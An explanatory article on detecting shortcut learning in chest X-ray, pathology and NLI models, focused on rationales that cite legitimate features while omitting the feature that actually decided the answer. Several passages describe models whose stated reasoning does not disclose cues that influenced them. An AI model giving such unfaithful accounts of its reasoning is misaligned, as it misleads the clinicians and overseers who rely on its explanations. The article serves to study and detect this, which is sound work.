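# Detecting shortcut learning when a model's stated reasoning cites only legitimate features

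## Shortcuts, legitimate features and stated reasoning

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model gets the right answers on its training data by using a feature that only happens to accompany them. The model then makes mistakes on data where the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning, which can be sound in what it includes but omit the feature that determined the answer. Detecting the shortcut then requires a method that doesn't rely on the model's stated reasoning.

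A hypothetical model is trained to read chest X-rays from two hospitals, A and B, and pneumonia is much more common among A's patients. Given a film from A, the model answers "pneumonia" and cites an opacity (a whitish patch where something denser than air fills the lung) in the right lower lobe. The opacity is really there, and a radiologist would accept it as evidence. The film also shows a small metal marker in the corner, and the two hospitals use different markers. When someone replaces A's marker with B's and leaves the rest of the image, including the opacity, unchanged, the model answers "no pneumonia".

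Although the case is invented, the marker is real. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a network could recognise a hospital partly by such a marker. The setting is also realistic. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, counted more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays with US regulatory clearance in early 2026, and 10 open-source models that can discuss such images in text.

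### Shortcuts, confounders and legitimate features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut: a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could fit those pictures using at least three rules: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network used location, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

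The word "shortcut" is more convenient as a name for the feature than for the rule. A shortcut, such as the marker, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails or is useless where people intend to use the model. A legitimate feature, such as the opacity, is one that a competent expert would accept as evidence for the answer in the intended use.

Both definitions depend heavily on the intended use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their bodies but the relevant feature if the task is to classify them by habitat. A patient's age is harder to classify as a shortcut or a legitimate feature than a metal marker is. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using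 shortcut testing*, point out that age can affect disease risk, so some reliance on it may be justified and some not.

"Confounder" has a strict meaning and a loose one. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together even though neither causes the other. In the pneumonia case, the confounder is the hospital, which determines which marker is on the film and, through the patients it admits, how often its films show pneumonia. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the word loosely, for the shortcut itself, which here is the marker. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021), for example, applies "confounding feature" to anything a person would clearly rule out. The strict meaning is worth keeping because removing the marker from every film would leave the confounder in place, and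 other features of the image may still reveal the hospital.

### How the models produce an answer

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. The network that Zech and colleagues used shrank each chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it through layers of arithmetic with about seven million adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to bring the network's probabilities closer to the labels on a set of example X-rays. The labels are the only guidance, and a "pneumonia" label doesn't indicate where in the image the pneumonia is, or that it has to be in the lungs.

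A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, as described in *CWCD* (2026), an image encoder turns the image into a list of visual features, and a small adapter converts these into the same numerical form as words. A language model then receives them along with the user's question. In MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google, the encoder turns each image into 256 units called tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). The language model generates its answer one token at a time, computing each from the image, the question and everything it has generated so far.

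Chain-of-thought reasoning is stated reasoning that comes before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as a series of intermediate steps that lead to the final answer, and shows that large models produce such steps after seeing a few examples. It became standard because it improves results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rise from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A rationale is any reasoning or explanation that a model states in words, before or after its answer, so a chain of thought is one kind of rationale. A clean rationale cites only legitimate features.

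When a VLM writes its rationale before its answer, the answer depends on both the rationale and the image itself. The marker can therefore influence the answer directly. It can also influence the answer through the rationale, by making the model more likely to write "opacity" there.

Training does not necessarily discourage either route. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model that writes a rationale and then a list of findings. The model first learned to imitate about 100,000 hospital reports, which a language model had rewritten in the style of a radiologist thinking aloud. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, using a score that rose with the overlap between its list and the correct labels, and fell for output in the wrong format and for text shorter than 400 tokens. No part of the score measured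 whether the reasoning was true. Radiologists presumably never give the hospital's marker as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, so a model that imitates their reports has no such sentence to copy.

It is not always obvious which text is the rationale. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's models can return the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and the settings. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning and the visible answer can also differ in whether they mention a hint that influenced the result.

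Medical studies usually report performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen film with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on a clinic's threshold for calling a film positive, or on why the model gives the scores it does. Suppose 300 of 1,000 films from hospital A show pneumonia, and 50 of 1,000 from hospital B. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every film with A's marker above every film without it has an AUC of about 0.72, because 86% of the pneumonia films carry that marker and only 42% of the others do.

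### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of an explanation that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. The rationale in the pneumonia case is plausible and describes the image accurately, but it is unfaithful because it omits what determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

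They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Expert approval therefore measures plausibility. The NVIDIA model shows how easily the two can be confused. Myronenko and colleagues describe its rationales as faithful, but their evidence about the text itself is a study in which two radiologists read ten cases. The radiologists mostly agreed that the reasoning stated key observations correctly (about 4.5 on a five-point scale), and with its help they finished reports on abnormal films in about 2.5 minutes instead of 5.5. These results suggest the tool is useful, but both could have been the same if the findings list had been based on markers.

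Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. If the opacity and the marker both raised the model's score for pneumonia, and neither would have been enough alone, a rationale that cites only the opacity gives part of the cause. A clean rationale may well be faithful, but its wording can't show whether it is, because "clean" describes what the rationale contains, while faithfulness depends on how it relates to the decision.

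### Four questions about one shortcut

To find out whether a model used a shortcut and hid it, it helps to ask separately whether the shortcut is available, encoded, used and disclosed, because each question needs different evidence.

| Question | A "yes" in the pneumonia case | Methods that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Available: does it predict the label in the data? | A's marker goes with pneumonia | Audits of the dataset |
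| Encoded: does the model represent it? | The marker can be read off the model's internal activity | Probes and other interpretability tools |
| Used: does the answer depend on it? | Swapping the marker changes the answer | Counterfactual tests; external validation, indirectly |
| Disclosed: does the rationale name it? | The text mentions the marker | Reading the rationale |

A shortcut can be available in the data without being encoded by the model. If the software crops the corners off every film, the marker still predicts pneumonia in the archive, but the model never receives it. Even if the corners are left in, a model may not encode the marker. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which networks trained with two equally predictive features tended to represent one of them, usually the one that was easier to decode from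 the untrained network. If hospital A's films are also slightly brighter than hospital B's, the model might use brightness instead of the marker. Swapping the marker would then not change its predictions, and an auditor who ran only that test would clear a model that still distinguishes the hospitals.

(Hermann and colleagues use "availability" for the ease with which a model can extract a feature, and "predictivity" for what the table calls available. Ease matters a good deal. In artificial data where the true feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, their networks still leaned on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, provided it was much the stronger signal in the input.)

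A data audit can be done without the model being investigated. One common tool is the partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each input, such as the question without the image, to measure how well that part predicts the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a medical model given only the text of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays got 55.3% right, a higher score than those of two systems that also received the image. In text datasets, the shortcut is often an annotation artifact, a pattern left by the people or programs that wrote the items, which reveals the label.

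A model can encode information that its later computation never uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To find out what a model encodes, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property, here the marker, from the model's internal activity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes reliably recovered grammatical properties from language models even when the models could not have used them for their task. Brown and colleagues compared chest X-ray models that encoded patients' age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would have given much the same result for each. Yet performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on data where age and diagnosis were unrelated, and by 47% in models trained on data where the two were correlated.

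Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. In a counterfactual test, an experimenter changes one feature of an input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the answer changes, as in the edited film. A cue is a feature that an experimenter adds to an input to see whether the answer follows it. To check the detection methods themselves, researchers deliberately build a shortcut into the training data, called a planted shortcut, so that they know in advance what the audit should find.

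In the pneumonia case, the model uses the marker without disclosing it, and experiments with cues have found language models doing the same. Disclosure does not prove use either, since a model might mention the marker when swapping it would have made no difference. A rationale might also mention the marker only to dismiss it. This still counts as an acknowledgment, which means any explicit mention of a cue, whether the model accepts or rejects it.

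### Why held-out testing misses shortcuts

Developers normally test a model on a random share of the data held out from training. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on this test, but one that relies on a shortcut can still do well, because a random split leaves the same correlations in the training and test data.

The check fails completely in the two-hospital example. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the films, the test set will hold about 60 pneumonia cases among 200 films from A and about 10 among 200 from B. The rule that uses only the marker again gets an AUC of about 0.72. A model that combines the marker with the opacity will probably outscore one that uses only the lungs, so a developer who chooses the model with the better test result will probably choose the one with the shortcut. Its rationales will not reveal the shortcut, because when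 it correctly answers "pneumonia", the film is likely to show a real finding that it can cite.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that tests on data from the same distribution as the training data cannot distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut that fits equally well. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, and they note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. Same-distribution tests are still in use, and Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list them among the reasons why shortcuts go unnoticed.

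External validation, which tests a model on data from a site that supplied none of its training data, breaks some of these correlations. At a hospital C, where every film carries C's own marker, the marker-only rule cannot rank the films, and its AUC drops to 0.5. But such a drop does not identify the feature responsible, and different patients or labelling habits at C could also cause one. If C shares the shortcut with A and B, the AUC may not drop at all.

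## Medical imaging models that learned the hospital, the scanner or the treatment

The 2018 study by Zech and colleagues has much the same design as the example of hospitals A, B and C, but with real patients. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They used X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to train neural networks to detect pneumonia, and kept Indiana's for external validation.

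According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, so knowing the hospital helped predict the label. Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also counted a film as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

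### How much of the score came from the hospital

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out films from those hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. It did worse on each hospital's held-out films separately, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's. The combined score is higher because most of the pairs of films compared in the combined test come from different hospitals, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank those pairs correctly.

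A rule that only sorts by hospital shows how far this goes. The rule ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film and treats films from the same hospital as tied. Let *p* be the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* the share of pneumonia-free films that come from NIH. The rule orders a pair correctly when the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability *pq*. Pairs from a single hospital are ties and count half. Therefore

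AUC = *pq* + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*] = (*p* + *q*)/2.

In the full dataset, 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia films are from Mount Sinai (*p* = 0.915), and 110,767 of the 138,648 other films are from NIH (*q* = 0.799). The average of *p* and *q* is 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test films, a subset with slightly different proportions, and got 0.861.

The same counts explain the joint network's AUC of 0.931. In 73% of the pairs, the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. In 25%, both films are from the same hospital, and in the remaining 2%, the pneumonia film is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai. A model that always ranked Mount Sinai films above NIH films, and matched the joint network's performance within each hospital, would have an AUC of about 0.93. The published result is therefore consistent with a mediocre pneumonia detector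 that also sorted films by hospital.

The AUC of 0.815 at Indiana was higher than the networks trained on a single hospital achieved there (0.756 and 0.725), so adding a second hospital may have helped. The misleading figure was the 0.931. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence that the networks used which hospital an X-ray came from by experimenting with the training data. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the share of cases from each hospital.

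| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well on internal and external tests. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on internal tests and the worse it did in Indiana.

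### Why removing the marker would not have helped

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the network highlighted the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to indicate left or right.

But the network could identify NIH films without the marker. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions and assessed the evidence from each region separately. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every film had at least 21 such regions. These counts may be somewhat high, because in a deep network a region's score also depends on the pixels around it.

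Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, avoided that problem by deleting parts of the image. They trained networks to identify which of four public chest X-ray datasets a film came from, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their best network still scored 99.3% on films cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out. It scored 99.0% when only the heart, lungs and nearby vessels were visible, and 88.6% when the films were reduced to white outlines of the organs. An outline contains no brightness or texture from the scanner, so part of the signal is probably in the patients or in how staff position them.

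Training and using a model at a single hospital does not solve the problem either. A third network separated Mount Sinai's portable films into inpatient and emergency-department films with no errors in 6,254 test cases. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were in inverted colours, with air in white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common in the inpatient films (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia as well.

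### Hip fractures, and knees that predicted beer

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied this within-hospital problem with 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Models given only the image predicted all 19 facts better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 and detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given no image, only the hospital-process facts known when the X-ray was taken, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

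(The 1.00 refers to predicting the scanner from the image. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, cite it as a case of scanner identity predicting fractures with perfect accuracy, which would be a far more alarming result and is not what the study found.)

To test whether the fracture model relied on these facts, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 fracture films in the test set and changed the fracture-free films they compared them with. The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen comparison films and 0.76 with films matched to the fractures on age and sex. Matching on all five patient facts lowered it to 0.67. Matching on the hospital-process facts as well lowered it to 0.52, with a confidence interval that included chance. An auditor who balanced the test set only by age and sex would have missed nearly all of this reliance.

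The Mount Sinai model was weak, though, and its design made this result likely. The researchers had compressed each image to ten numbers before fitting the fracture classifier, and the model of scanner used was the best predictor of eight of them. They ran the same kind of matching test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide model cropped each film to the hip joint and processed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the Mount Sinai model shrank the whole film to 299 by 299. It also had twice as many training films, with fractures in 12% of them. A model evidently doesn't always use the scanner information in an image, and that information is less useful for prediction when the fracture is clearly visible.

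Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained small networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans or beer, targets with no medical basis (Medical Independent, 2025). The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account by the researchers' own institution, attributes the results to confounders such as the clinical site and the X-ray equipment. The networks could also learn the year of the X-ray, and blocking one such shortcut led them to learn another. Anatomy may also have contributed, since men and women have different knees and probably different drinking habits, but even then the AUC of 0.73 would not be evidence that the knee contains a sign of beer drinking.

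The films came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public dataset. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of 33 studies published up to 2026, found that 97% of them trained models on this dataset and only 27% carried out external validation. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC (0.87). The review notes that whether a patient has surgery also depends on access to care, so a model can predict surgery well from factors that have little to do with the joint.

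### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

These networks are small by current standards. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. The model converts each new image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer fits a small classifier to the embeddings. The image encoder inside a VLM works similarly, so any trace of the hospital in its output is available to the language model that writes the diagnosis and the rationale.

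*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 public models, including the image encoders of the medical VLMs MedGemma and LLaVA-Med. The test used 20,000 chest X-rays from a collection that no model's documentation lists as training data. On average, a simple classifier using a model's embeddings identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner 85.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. It identified which of 37 institutions the X-ray came from 46.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the same guessing strategy. The accuracy for institutions is far below the 99.9% reported in 2018, but the task was harder because the classifier had to choose among 37 institutions instead of three and could not adjust the underlying network.

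Tests of whether a model has learned to recognize the hospital depend on accurate hospital labels. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) used a dataset without verified hospital labels, so its probes predicted which folder an image came from. According to the paper, predicting the folder correctly does not establish that the model can identify a hospital.

The evidence is stronger in pathology, where models examine slides of tissue. Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slides slightly differently. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, assembled 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and tested ten foundation models on them. A simple classifier using the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but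 the cancer type with only 83%.

They also proposed a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They then counted, across all patches, how many of these neighbours shared the patch's cancer type and how many shared its centre, and divided the first total by the second. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the centre does. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

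De Jong and colleagues linked this encoding to classification errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre were irrelevant, a fifth of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. However, this method is unusually vulnerable to centre effects because it cannot learn to ignore the part of the embedding that reflects the centre.

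In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres with a benchmark called PathoROB, and found robustness deficits in every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

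PathoROB uses a revised index that runs from 0 to 1. It counts only the neighbours that match a patch in class or in hospital but not both, and gives the share that match in class. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Further training can raise the scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used images of the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners to train seven models to give matching spots similar embeddings. Their scores rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, with little change in how well the embeddings separated the tissue classes. The team also used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

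The remaining signal does not necessarily do harm. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), the scanner could be identified from the embeddings of all 11 blood-cell models, but how well it could be identified had almost no correlation (about −0.09) with how much performance a model lost on new datasets. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, describes the robustness of several foundation models as encouraging, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. These models included Virchow, which had an index below 1 in the test by de Jong and colleagues. A foundation model makes the hospital signal easy for a classifier to use, but the signal helps the classifier fit the developer's training data only if the hospital predicts the label in that data.

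### Chest drains

A hospital marker is easy to recognize as a shortcut, since nobody would defend it as evidence of pneumonia. Other features are harder to classify because they predict disease at every hospital, and some are partly legitimate.

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often let the air out through a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH chest X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax X-ray in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without.

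Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model was therefore weakest on the patients an emergency department would most need it to find. External validation would not necessarily reveal this, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so the correlation also holds at other hospitals. The drain is still a shortcut, because it doesn't help the model find untreated cases.

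Whether a drain counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. If a hospital wants to search its archive for past cases of pneumothorax, a drain is reasonable evidence. Evaluators therefore need to state which patients the model is for, then test it on those patients. For emergency use, the relevant figure is the 0.77 for untreated cases. That figure doesn't prove that the model used the drain, since the untreated cases might have been harder to see. Proving it would require adding or removing a drain in the same film.

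Radiologists routinely list tubes and lines in their reports, so a VLM trained on such reports may well mention that a drain is present. Its rationale would then include the shortcut without disclosing that the diagnosis depended on it.

### Portable scanners

Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to be moved. At Mount Sinai, 80% of the films with a recorded scanner type were portable. Zech and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to give portable films a higher probability of pneumonia, and that such a network might generalise well but still be of little clinical use.

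Inferring a higher risk of pneumonia from a portable scanner is sound, because very ill inpatients do have more pneumonia. But the doctor who ordered a bedside X-ray already knows how ill the patient is and wants to know what the lungs look like. One can test whether the model helps with that by calculating its AUC separately for portable and fixed scanners. If both figures are close to the overall AUC, the model is adding information from the image. If both are much lower, as happened when the joint pneumonia network was tested on one hospital at a time, much of the overall score came from telling the two kinds of film apart. The correlation also depends on hospital policy. If a hospital started using portable scanners for routine patients, a model that relied on scanner type would overestimate those patients' risk.

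### Age and sex

Age is the strongest candidate for a legitimate feature, since older people break their hips more often at any hospital. Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether a model should use it depends on who combines the evidence. A tool that makes the decision alone can benefit from using the patient's age. But if a tool gives a radiologist a score for the image, age may be counted twice, because the radiologist will also take it into account. Suppose that being over 80 doubles the odds of a fracture. If the score already includes that doubling and the radiologist applies it again, the final estimate will quadruple the odds instead of doubling them.

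They simulated this double counting with a formula that treated the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. Its AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that learned from the image and the details together, but above the 0.79 for the details alone. The image score therefore still improved prediction in this simulation, despite the double counting.

Two checks would settle most of the argument about age. The first is whether the person reading the score will take the patient's age into account separately. If so, the model should perform well among patients of similar age, which the matched test sets of Badgeley and colleagues measure directly. The second is whether the model gives age the right weight for the clinic that will use it. Comparing predicted with actual fracture rates in each age group at that clinic would show whether the model had learned too steep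 a relationship between age and fracture risk from its training data.

Sex can be handled in the same way where it affects the risk of disease. A model that is less accurate for one sex isn't necessarily using sex to make its predictions, though it is a common mistake to infer this. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap in accuracy between men and women in pneumothorax detection. The proportion of patients with chest drains differed between the sexes, and once the drains were balanced, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent sex bias had come from the treatment. Differences in the mix of diseases can also produce a misleading gap, so *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) sampled the same findings and labels for every demographic group.

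Finding sex in a model's embeddings doesn't show that its diagnoses depend on sex, and the detection methods are unreliable. Cajas and colleagues ran 13 of them on seven image models and found that three reported a shortcut even in artificial data that had none. Of the other ten, between three and five flagged sex, depending on the model. To show that a diagnosis depends on sex, an auditor would have to compare men and women with the same findings and treatment, and check whether the model still scores them differently.

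## Text models that learned the habits of question writers

The shortcuts in the X-ray studies came from hospitals' scanners, patients and treatments. In text datasets, shortcuts often come from the people who wrote the questions. Someone who has to invent hundreds of wrong answers falls into habits, and a model can score well by learning those habits instead of the task. Researchers first measured this on pairs of sentences. The same problem affects the medical question sets that developers now use to test VLMs. It is more complicated there because the models also write detailed descriptions of images they have not received.

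### Sentences that gave away their own labels

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The correct label depends on the premise, since "The man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others. A model that sees only hypotheses should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

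The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers used photo captions as premises and paid online crowd workers to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each caption. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one added a motive (she was selling the sticks to provide for her family), and the contradictory one denied that she was taking money for them.

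Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that drew on more kinds of text, it got about 53%, compared with 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network, which was more accurate than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

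Some single words almost determined the label. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. The captions mostly described people doing things, and workers had evidently found that the quickest way to contradict one was to write that the people were sleeping. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and to contain words like "because". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included a worked example that described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues found that both words had become signs of entailment.

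A hypothesis-only model can learn facts about the world as well as annotation artifacts. In one of the ten datasets, the task was to judge whether the participants in an event were sentient, and the network correctly classified "experts" as sentient and "the campaign" as not sentient. Such knowledge still allows a model to answer without reading the premise.

Expert writers have habits too. In MedNLI, doctors wrote hypotheses to go with premises taken from intensive care patients' notes. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) reports that a model given only the hypotheses scored 62.6%, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the most common label. To contradict a note about a very ill patient, the doctors tended to write that something was normal, and 83.8% of the pairs that fit this pattern were contradictions.

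Language models that write test items leave similar clues to the answers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often label machine-written hypotheses without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so different models may leave some of the same clues.

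### Did the full models use these habits?

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that a shortcut is available in the data. To test whether models given both sentences used it, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into an easy set, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard set, which it had mislabelled. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only the same word patterns as the classifier would have failed almost all the hard items, so the 72.7% score is also evidence that the model used the premise.

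McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a shortcut more directly. Suppose the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". A model could reach the right label, entailment, by working out who paid whom or by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the two methods give different answers. The hypothesis no longer follows, but a model that relies on word overlap will still answer "entailment" because the premise still contains all the hypothesis's words.

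McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, contains 30,000 items built from templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower rules, one for unbroken strings of words and one for complete clauses. The relevant rule gives the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly always right when the rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong, where guessing would get 50%. BERT got 0% on items that swapped subject and object.

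MultiNLI, the training data, had 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to steer the models away from the rule. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the failures. A hypothesis-only classifier could not have detected this shortcut, because the hypothesis is the same in both versions of the judge and actor item.

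Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, reached a more favourable result with the opposite kind of edit. They chose items that simple models could already label, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the right label changed. For example, one hypothesis had a girl riding her ox in a desert, and they changed the premise so that she was in the Sahara instead of a green field. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the correct new label for about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items, but for only 42% of those where the label changed from neutral to entailment.

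*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that reliance on such cues depended on both. So an artifact in a dataset is a reason to test the models trained on it, which may or may not rely on the artifact.

### Medical exam questions

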